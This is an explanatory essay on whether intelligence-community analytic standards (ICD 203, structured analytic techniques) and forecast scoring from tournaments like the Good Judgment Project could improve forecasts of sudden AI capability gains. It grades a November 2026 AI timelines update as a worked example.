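# Applying Intelligence Analysis Standards to Forecasts of AI Capability Jumps

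## Intelligence standards, forecast scores and AI capability jumps

Intelligence agencies have to judge things they cannot see, such as a rival's weapons programme, and events that have not happened yet. Analytic tradecraft is the set of methods and standards their analysts use to turn evidence into such judgments. The main written statement of it in the United States is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a short order that applies to all the country's intelligence agencies. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) do similar work without shared standards. They judge what AI systems will be able to do in one year or in five from partial evidence, because companies keep some of it private. Sudden gains are the hardest to forecast, and it is an open question whether the agencies' rules would help with them.

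### Estimates and ICD 203

Sherman Kent, an early CIA analyst, used aerial photographs of an airfield to explain what an estimate is in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). The crew knew their aircraft's position and the camera recorded what was on the ground, so the airfield's existence is about as close to plain fact as intelligence gets. Calling it a *military* airfield is a judgment, based on the evidence that only military aircraft stand on it, many in protected bays, and that its support area resembles those of known military sites. Kent reckoned that such evidence makes the case "90 percent of the way". An estimate is a judgment of this kind about the present or the future.

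The most formal American examples are National Intelligence Estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes how the agencies produce them. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, circulates terms of reference that define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it together, and the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence then consider the result. An agency that disagrees may include its own view in the text or a footnote, but the conclusions are the Director's official position. These estimates deal with foreign developments, so they would not cover what a Californian laboratory will train next, but AI forecasters could borrow the process.

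The written standards grew out of two failures, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a 2002 estimate that wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. These failures prompted Congress to require in 2004 that the agencies evaluate their products for sound tradecraft, including how well analysts express uncertainty (National Intelligence University, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued ICD 203 in 2007 to implement that law. It revised the directive in 2015 and amended it in 2022 and 2023. The amendments kept the standards unchanged but gave more independence to the ombuds, the official who hears complaints about bias and political pressure, and made training annual. As signed in 2015, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* required only that agencies cover the standards in their training programmes.

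Under the current text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which in plain words tell analysts to:

1. Describe the sources, data and methods behind a judgment and how good they are, including their age, accuracy and possible bias.
2. State how uncertain each major judgment is, explain why, and name indicators that would change that uncertainty.
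3. Keep evidence, assumptions and judgments apart, and explain what follows if a crucial assumption is wrong.
4. Assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially where uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have a large impact.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications of the analysis.
6. Put the main message first and argue for it clearly, without hiding contrary information.
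7. Tell readers whether a judgment has changed since the last product, and what new information or reasoning changed it.
8. Make the most accurate judgment that the information allows, and do not avoid a hard call for fear of being wrong.
9. Use charts, tables and images where they convey a point better than text.

A reviewer can check most of the standards on this list by reading the product on the day it appears, but has to wait for events to check whether a forecast was accurate. Even then, the reviewer can check it only if the analyst was specific about the likelihood, timing and nature of the outcome, as ODNI asks analysts to be.

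### Likelihood and confidence

For likelihood, meaning the probability that an event occurs or a claim is true, analysts must take their words from one of two fixed sets. Each term corresponds to a range of percentages:

| Range | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
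| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands leave out 0 and 100 percent, and neighbouring bands share endpoints, so a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The bands also vary a good deal in width. For surprises, the low-probability bands at the top of the table matter most, but "very unlikely" covers everything from 5 to 20 percent. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for a disaster would want to know where in that range the probability falls.

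A confidence level (low, moderate or high) rates how sound the basis for a judgment is. The National Intelligence University uses two invented countries to show how this differs from probability. An analyst writes that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, then says in a separate sentence that the analysts have moderate confidence in this judgment, and explains why. "Probably" means the chance of invasion is 55 to 80 percent, while "moderate" describes the sources and reasoning behind that estimate, which gives the reader some idea of how much one good new report might change it.

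ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule grew out of 2013 guidance, issued after senior readers complained that the agencies' confidence statements confused them. Confidence and likelihood are still related, though. According to the university's paper, it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then profess low confidence, presumably because an analyst with so weak a basis should not give a probability near 95 percent. ICD 203 gives no criteria for distinguishing low, moderate and high confidence.

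### Structured analytic techniques

ODNI also requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". The best-known candidates are structured analytic techniques (SATs), step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased. The CIA's handbook of SATs, *A Tradecraft Primer*, presents them as a way to deal with complex events, ambiguous information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, divides them into diagnostic, contrarian and imaginative techniques.

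Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments easier to inspect. In a key assumptions check, analysts list their assumptions and question each one. In a quality of information check, they review their sources to identify the reports their analysis relies on most and see whether anything corroborates them. Indicators, or signposts, are what one would expect to see if a given development were under way; analysts list them in advance and review the list periodically. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), analysts rate each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

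Analysts use contrarian techniques to challenge the prevailing view. A devil's advocate builds the strongest case against it. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue rival positions, sometimes before a jury of colleagues. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, analysts take an event that most of their peers dismiss and work out how it could happen and what would give early warning of it. "What if?" analysis starts from the assumption that the event has already happened. An AI forecasting team might suppose that a new model has just done a year of a laboratory's research in a week, then work backwards to what must have led to it.

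Imaginative techniques widen the range of possibilities that analysts consider. In brainstorming, analysts collect ideas without criticism and sort them afterwards. Outside-in thinking starts from broad economic, political or technological forces that specialists tend to leave out. In red team analysis, people play the adversary, often by writing memos in a foreign leader's voice. For alternative futures analysis, analysts pick two important and uncertain forces, cross them to get four scenarios, and give each scenario its own signposts.

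The term "red team" is ambiguous here. Red-teaming an estimate means assigning people to attack a forecast's assumptions and reasoning, which is closer to devil's advocacy than to role-playing a foreign leader. AI companies use the term differently, for testers who attack a model.

### Scoring forecasts

None of these procedures comes with a measure of whether the forecast was any good. Forecasting researchers mostly use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that some AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year. If no system passes, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If one does, it is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A second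 forecaster who said 30 percent would score 0.09 or 0.49. Saying 50 percent earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula also adds the error on the "no" side, which doubles every figure, so some published scores run from 0 to 2.)

A single score reveals little, since the forecaster who said 10 percent may have been right about the odds and unlucky. An average over many questions is more informative. If three of ten similar events occur, a forecaster who always said 10 percent averages 0.25 and one who always said 30 percent averages 0.21. Honest forecasts also get the best expected score. When the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is smallest when q equals p, and the second is due to chance, so no forecaster can reduce it.

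Under that formula, a large relative error about a rare event changes the expected score only slightly. Suppose events have a true chance of 10 percent, and one forecaster says 10 percent while another says 2 percent. The second is wrong by a factor of five, which could matter a great deal to someone planning for the event. Yet their expected scores differ by only 0.08², or 0.0064, much less than the variation due to chance on any one question. It takes about 225 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling a real difference from noise. AI questions are rarely independent, because one strong new model can settle a dozen of them at once.

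Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the events they gave a 20 percent chance occur. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In the example of ten events of which three occur, a forecaster who says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated. Suppose another forecaster says 60 percent for five of the events, three of which occur, and 0 percent for the other five, none of which occur. This forecaster is equally well calibrated, but the average Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.12 because the forecasts separate the events better.

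Aggregation means combining many people's forecasts into one, for example by taking the mean or the median. The mean forecast scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, by exactly their variance, whether or not the event happens. If one person says 10 percent and another 50 percent, their mean forecast of 30 percent scores 0.04 better than the average of their two scores. The best forecaster in the group may still score better than the mean. The method of combining also matters, since forecasts of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent have a median of 10 but a mean of about 19. The forecast of 60 has little effect on the median, which is sensible if that forecaster is unreliable but a mistake if they have noticed something the others missed. National Intelligence Estimates also merge many views, but through negotiation. The Congressional Research Service cites John McLaughlin, then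 a senior CIA official, as complaining that this process waters judgments down.

### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a gain in AI ability to which forecasts based on the earlier record gave a low probability. A gain of any size can qualify, even a modest one, provided that forecasters thought it unlikely. A test would need a numerical threshold for "low", and 20 percent, the top of the second-lowest probability band in ICD 203, would be reasonable. A single jump does not show that a forecaster did badly, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance to each of fifty possible jumps should expect about five to happen.

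Jumps can come about in three ways, which can be compared by their effect on the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The first is a faster trend. In an invented example, the best system's horizon is one hour and has been doubling every seven months, so extending the trend gives about 11 hours after two years. If the doubling time immediately drops to four months, the horizon will instead reach 64 hours. This may happen without any single new model looking shocking, and a forecaster who kept refitting the trend would have had many chances to notice the change.

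A break in trend is more abrupt. For example, a new training method might raise the horizon from one hour to sixteen in a single step. Refitting the line would not help predict this, because the earlier points contain no sign of the change. A forecaster using only the record could at most assign some probability to a step of that size.

A gain may also have existed inside a laboratory before outsiders could see it. The company may have reached sixteen hours by ordinary increments over most of a year and released only the last model. In that case its staff saw no jump, and outsiders were wrong about the present. Their position was much like that of Kent's analyst looking at the airfield, because they were judging a fact that somebody else already knew.

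A faster trend, a true break and a hidden gain can all appear on a public chart as a point far above the line, but they call for different remedies. More frequent measurement would catch a faster trend early but help little with a true break, for which forecasters need to widen their distributions and consider alternatives seriously. The obvious remedy for a hidden gain is access to what the laboratory knows, and even clever reasoning from the public record is a poor substitute.

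There are roughly three views on how to forecast jumps in AI capability better. The first is that AI forecasters should adopt intelligence agencies' standards. The second is that they should score forecasts, find out who forecasts well and combine those people's numbers, whatever methods they use. The third is that forecasters mainly lack good measurements and early warning. The underlying disagreement is over whether the process people use to make a forecast affects its accuracy.

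The intelligence agencies have worked under ICD 203 for years, but Artner and colleagues found that the agencies' regular reviews of their own products do not try to assess accuracy. They also found that none of the agencies whose staff they interviewed in 2014 routinely measured how SATs affect the quality of analysis. There appears to be no controlled trial of these techniques on AI capability questions, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields, mainly intelligence work, political forecasting and psychology experiments.

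## The case for adopting intelligence standards

People who want forecasters to follow intelligence standards usually want them to keep using numbers. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose combining numerical forecasting with those standards. Writing for American intelligence analysts, they argue that probabilistic reasoning, numerical statements of uncertainty and careful question design all fit the principles in the agencies' directives. They treat forecasting as a supporting discipline that analysts can use alongside scenario planning, red team analysis and other structured analytic techniques, to "complement and enhance, not replace, established tradecraft". Many AI forecasters already state probabilities, so they would be adding the tradecraft to their existing methods.

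Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed many current and former national security officials, among others, and then recommended that intelligence agencies write probabilities and forecasts into their tradecraft guidelines. It also recommended explicit percentages and a forecasting platform in a central office such as ODNI, which would give readers some context for each combined forecast.

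Jackisch, of the Methodology Lab at the BND (Germany's foreign intelligence service), offers a more specific rule in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (2026). An analyst starts from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases, and then proposes a departure from it based on what is special about the present case. The analyst's confidence determines how much of that departure to keep. Suppose gains of a certain size have come in 10 percent of past years, and an analyst who has studied the latest models thinks the chance this year is 50 percent. If moderate confidence keeps half the departure (an invented weight), the estimate is 30 percent. Confidence therefore changes the probability itself, whereas under ICD 203 it is stated alongside the probability. The rule would restrain a forecaster who has a vivid story and little evidence, but also one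 who had correctly spotted a break in trend and did not yet have much evidence for it.

SATs could fit into a forecaster's routine at several points. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, who had earned a top accuracy score, describes starting with a base rate, breaking the problem into parts, building a quantitative model and revising as data arrive. Alternative futures analysis could come before these steps, to suggest which questions are worth asking. A key assumptions check would suit the modeling step, since much of the judgment in building a model goes into its parameters. Forecasters could also list indicators in advance to decide which new data should prompt a revision.

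### Readers who cannot check

The case for applying intelligence standards to AI forecasts depends a good deal on who reads the forecasts. Officials can rarely rerun a forecaster's model, and they cannot look inside a laboratory. They have to decide how far to trust a document, and small differences in wording can mislead them.

Something like this happened in August 2026. The AI company Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading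 indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The public sentence may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but an official reading it would have thought the threshold further off than the company's own staff did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. ICD 203 would have required an analyst to state how likely it was that the factor exceeded two, and why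 the answer was uncertain.

Intelligence agencies have long written for readers who may not see the raw material. ODNI encourages analysts to write source summary statements, which assess the source base as a whole and identify the sources that matter most to the main judgments. Analysts can also describe a single source's access, motivation, expertise and possible bias, and the chance that someone is using it to deceive. An AI company could provide most of this information without revealing how it trains its models. METR already does something similar. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assesses whether Anthropic has supplied adequate information for each major claim, and tries to mark where non-public evidence informed its own conclusions.

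ICD 203 also requires every agency to review its own products against the standards and report to ODNI each year. ODNI runs a wider programme of reviews and prepares the findings for Congress. AI forecasters have attentive critics, some of them very good, but no one is responsible for checking their forecasts.

Supporters can argue for the standards even if they do not improve accuracy. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, says that analysts do quite well when they extend a trend, but that for a break from the norm "even the most seasoned analyst regresses to throwing darts". If that is true of AI, no procedure will give officials a reliable date for a jump, but the standards could still help them see what a forecast depends on and what to watch for. Gustafson defends structured analytic techniques (SATs) in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* because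 they force analysts to spell out their reasoning and consider other explanations. In the small sample that Artner and colleagues reviewed, the products that used SATs addressed a broader range of possible outcomes, which is useful to planners even if the central estimate is no better.

### Grading a forecast from November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for a 2025 scenario about superhuman AI. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a large change in the group's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They mainly forecast the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could keep only one. Daniel Kokotajlo's had been the earliest forecast, with a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2029. Now they all thought it would likely arrive in 2027, barring a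 substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The authors never signed up to ICD 203, so the grades below test the standards as much as the forecast.

| Standard | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources and methods | Fair | Clear about its main source, less so about that source's limits |
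| 2. Uncertainty | Fair | Gives numbers, but one range covers three ICD 203 bands |
| 3. Evidence, assumptions and judgments | Good | "If they're right" marks the key estimate as an assumption |
| 4. Alternatives | Fair | Many methods, most of them extrapolations |
| 5. Relevance | Good | Covers pausing, alignment and theft of model weights |
| 6. Clear message | Good | Main forecasts near the top, though the title is firmer than the numbers |
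| 7. Change of view | Very good | States old odds, new odds and the evidence behind the change |
| 8. Accuracy | Open | Commits to dates, which have not arrived |
| 9. Visual information | Good | One chart compares the results of the methods |

The lowest grades concern evidence from inside the laboratory. Lifland and colleagues write that "the single biggest source" for their change of view was a report by METR published five days earlier. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's employee surveys and its internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain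 this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it withheld information that could help other developers move faster.

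Lifland and colleagues report METR's central figure, its range of 1.3 to 3, and its hedge about the 80 percent. This is much more careful than the summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which gives only "around twice as quickly". But their paragraph introducing the estimate omits the redactions and refers to AI progress in general, though METR measured well-defined tasks. A source description under ICD 203 should mention both the redactions and the type of task next to the number. It should probably also mention that AI companies, including Anthropic, supply METR with access and tokens. This need not have biased anyone, but an official would want to know it.

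Intelligence analysts also worry about circular reporting, in which one source reaches the reader by several routes and looks like several sources. Cotra's post on the same METR report, for example, appeared four days before the update. Cotra works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report, and thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. An official who read the METR report, Cotra's post and the update might count three confirmations, even though all three depend largely on the same 11 weeks at one company.

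The key assumption is the size of the speed-up due to AI alone, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.7 based on METR's figures. Attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale comes close to that figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives 1.3. Lifland and colleagues then keep only the runs of their own model in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in these runs is February 2027. They test one variation, which also requires a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, and it moves the predicted dates later. ICD 203 tells analysts to explain what follows if a crucial assumption fails, and the forecast for a speed-up of 1.3 would be an obvious one to show an official.

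The paper's other methods give later dates. A straight-line extension of recent progress gives July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty in the parameters is treated. Extending Anthropic's graph of how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The paper warns that such self-reports may be too optimistic. Using several methods is useful because it shows that their dates differ by more than a year. To meet the fourth standard, though, an analyst would also want rival explanations of the evidence, such as that Anthropic sped up for some reason other than AI. Extending several curves from the same few years does not test those explanations.

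"Likely" would mean 55 to 80 percent in an American intelligence product. The range of 35 to 65 percent runs from "unlikely" through "roughly even chance" to "likely", and the sentence that states it does not make clear whether the authors disagree with one another or are all equally unsure. They come close to a confidence statement when they say that modelling errors are possible but "very unlikely" to undermine the main conclusions. This covers mistakes in their own modelling but not the possibility that METR's estimate is too high, which seems the larger risk.

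They do best on the seventh standard, explaining a change of view. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were slightly shorter and that they felt "somewhat more confident". In November they say plainly that the new evidence was unlikely under their model. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. They then look for what went wrong, and admit that they could not reach strong conclusions. The group seems to explain its changes regularly, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives the old date, the new date and the reasons for the change.

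Because they published the 4 percent, a reader can ask whether they changed their minds by the right amount. Suppose a forecaster fully trusted the August model and so began with a 4 percent chance that the true speed-up was at least 1.7. Suppose also that an assessment like METR's would give a figure this high 60 percent of the time if the speed-up really were that large, and 10 percent of the time if it were smaller. (Both of these numbers are invented.) After reading the report, the forecaster should put the chance at

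(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.20,

or 20 percent. On those numbers it would still be more likely that METR had overestimated than that the speed-up was so large. To move as far as Lifland and colleagues did, one has to think METR's evidence much stronger than this, or the August model much weaker. They evidently did lose some faith in the model, since they went looking for its faults.

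*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but thinks that forecasters who changed their estimates in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. On that view, the 4 percent estimate was the mistake. Both criticisms are possible only because there is a written record of what the forecasters believed in August.

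On accuracy, the eighth standard, the forecasters make a difficult judgment. Their main milestone will be hard to verify, however, because it depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff, which outsiders may not learn for some time. They have at least shown that they will check their own work. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

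Separately from the nine standards, ODNI's directive requires that analysts not let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgments. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. The November update says that if the forecast is right, it is "incredibly urgent to pause" or substantially slow frontier development. The authors may well want a pause because of what they forecast, which would be reasonable, but a sceptical official will wonder whether wanting a pause also influenced the forecast. Intelligence analysts normally leave recommendations to others partly to avoid that suspicion. The AI Futures Project could avoid it by publishing the forecast and the recommendation separately.

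### Well-made forecasts that turn out wrong

An obvious objection is that a forecast can meet every standard and still be wrong. The August update is a fair example. It added new methods, explained why, and admitted "huge weaknesses" in the old one, including that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. A reviewer using ICD 203 would have rated much of this highly. Less than three months later, an estimate came out that the update's model had given almost no chance. If METR is right, the better methods had made the forecasters more confident without revealing what was going on inside Anthropic. The gain was at least partly hidden, and better tradecraft alone would not have uncovered it.

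Defenders of the standards reply that a visible argument lets other people find the error, sometimes before events do. For example, METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. By reading the argument, the reviewers found that it missed the possibility of substantial acceleration. They also found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

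*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) already examines the November update in a similar way. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. He or she challenges the forecast's step from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats experts at nearly everything. Sceptics say this step requires data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, so it doesn't answer their objection. Tadepalli also suggests that Anthropic sped up because it had more compute for experiments, whereas METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 and the broader system does not, people will know which assumption to check first.

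This reply has some force, but it works only if someone checks and can see the evidence. METR's reviewers had access to some non-public material. Learning from errors is also slow. In *Spook Heuristics*, Raymond (2026) recommends doing what intelligence analysts do: write down what one would expect to see if a source were right, then use the pattern of misses to decide which of its claims to discount. Raymond says this takes months or years. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts about once a quarter, so if its November forecast is right, it will have time for only a few more updates before the event it is trying to predict.

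## The case for scoring and combining forecasters

The psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and David Mandel judge forecasters only by their accuracy, whether they use ACH, a spreadsheet or a hunch. They collect probabilities on hundreds of questions, score them once the outcomes are known, and work out who did well and what helped. Then they combine the better forecasts into one. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends tournaments as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities on which topics.

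Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence agencies do not keep score like this, so they do not know which biases their analysts have. An agency could follow ICD 203 closely for a decade and still not know whether its analysts are too bold or too timid.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament among five university-based groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and combined their answers in its own way, and IARPA scored all five groups on the same measure. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock, Mellers and others, had the best forecasts in both of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project achieved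 this.

The project started its first year with 2,246 participants and its second with 1,648, most of them returning. Over the two years they forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts at any time. The project paid them a flat fee, so the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard.

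In the tournament's first year, the researchers also randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training. The probability module took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more futures and use decision trees, which is fairly close to what intelligence agencies call imaginative techniques. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training helped more.

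The researchers also randomised how people worked. Some forecast alone, some did so but could see the spread of other people's answers, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. The teams did best and the isolated forecasters worst. At the end of the year the researchers put the 60 top performers, about the best 2 percent, in five elite teams. They called them superforecasters, a term now used for anyone selected for top accuracy in past tournaments.

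The average Brier scores from the second year are below. Mellers and colleagues use the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
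| Team, probability training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8 percent, and teamwork lowered the score of untrained people by about 18 percent. Superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone. They were also about as accurate in the first week of a question as trained individuals were in the last week, when much of the news was already known. This is encouraging for AI forecasting, where early answers are much more useful than late ones.

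If the superforecasters had merely been lucky in the first year, their scores should have slipped back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) found that this did not happen in either of the next two years. It is harder to say how much of their advantage was talent, because they also had unusually good teammates and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question when members of ordinary teams made 1.6. The experiment cannot separate these causes because the project did not randomly send some of its best people back to work alone. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork all predicted accuracy among 743 participants.

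Finally, the project combined its forecasters' predictions. Its best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. In a rough ranking by Tetlock, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10 percent, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20 percent, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 percent. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score.

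Forecasters did badly on the first-year question that is most interesting for anyone worried about jumps. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the base rate, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question and untrained people working alone scored about 0.66, the same as if they had said 15 percent and 19 percent throughout.

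The better methods produced a worse score on this question because they had made people more confident that nothing would happen. A single miss is no evidence against the methods, which performed well across 199 questions. But a capability jump is by definition an event that forecasters thought unlikely, and a project that selects people by their average score mostly selects for skill at other kinds of questions.

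### Cautious analysts and overconfident officials

The most detailed public record of an intelligence unit's accuracy comes from Canada. Between 2005 and 2011, fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government assigned numerical probabilities to the forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had experts from outside the unit check the outcomes of 1,514 forecasts.

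The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas someone who always stated the overall base rate would have scored 0.240. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

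The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. For example, events they called 75 percent likely happened more than 75 percent of the time. An account of the study in the Canadian magazine Policy Options says it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time, but the underconfidence was stronger for difficult questions and for those that mattered most to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers.

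One reason to discount these results is that Mandel and Barnes left two groups of forecasts out of the main results. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for anyone to say clearly whether they had come true, and others had no number because the analyst had written "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes put both groups back in with middling values, the Brier score rose only to between 0.09 and 0.10. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and was able to code 2,013 of them. These were again accurate and underconfident, and the researchers found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason.

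Supporters of intelligence standards can claim some credit for this record. A manager, and usually colleagues and other officials, reviewed the Canadian forecasts before publication, so the forecasts came out of a good, ordinary agency process. But Mandel and Barnes had no comparison group of unreviewed forecasts, so nobody can say how much the process contributed. Mandel and Barnes had to score the forecasts to discover that the analysts were underconfident.

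Mandel and Barnes then corrected for the bias after the fact by replacing each forecast with a more extreme one from the unit's own scale, so that 75 percent became 90 percent, for example, and 25 percent became 10. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. However, the same rule turned every 10 percent forecast into 0. That improves the average over hundreds of ordinary forecasts, but it would remove the low-probability warnings that a planner concerned with AI jumps wants to keep.

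In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in a much larger group. Nearly 1,900 military officers and civilian officials, most of them at war colleges in NATO countries, made more than 60,000 judgments about whether statements were true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true less than 60 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

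Friedman gave some of the officials a short text before the survey, explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. Those officials spent about two minutes reading it and scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who did not see it. They still did worse than a person who always says 50 percent.

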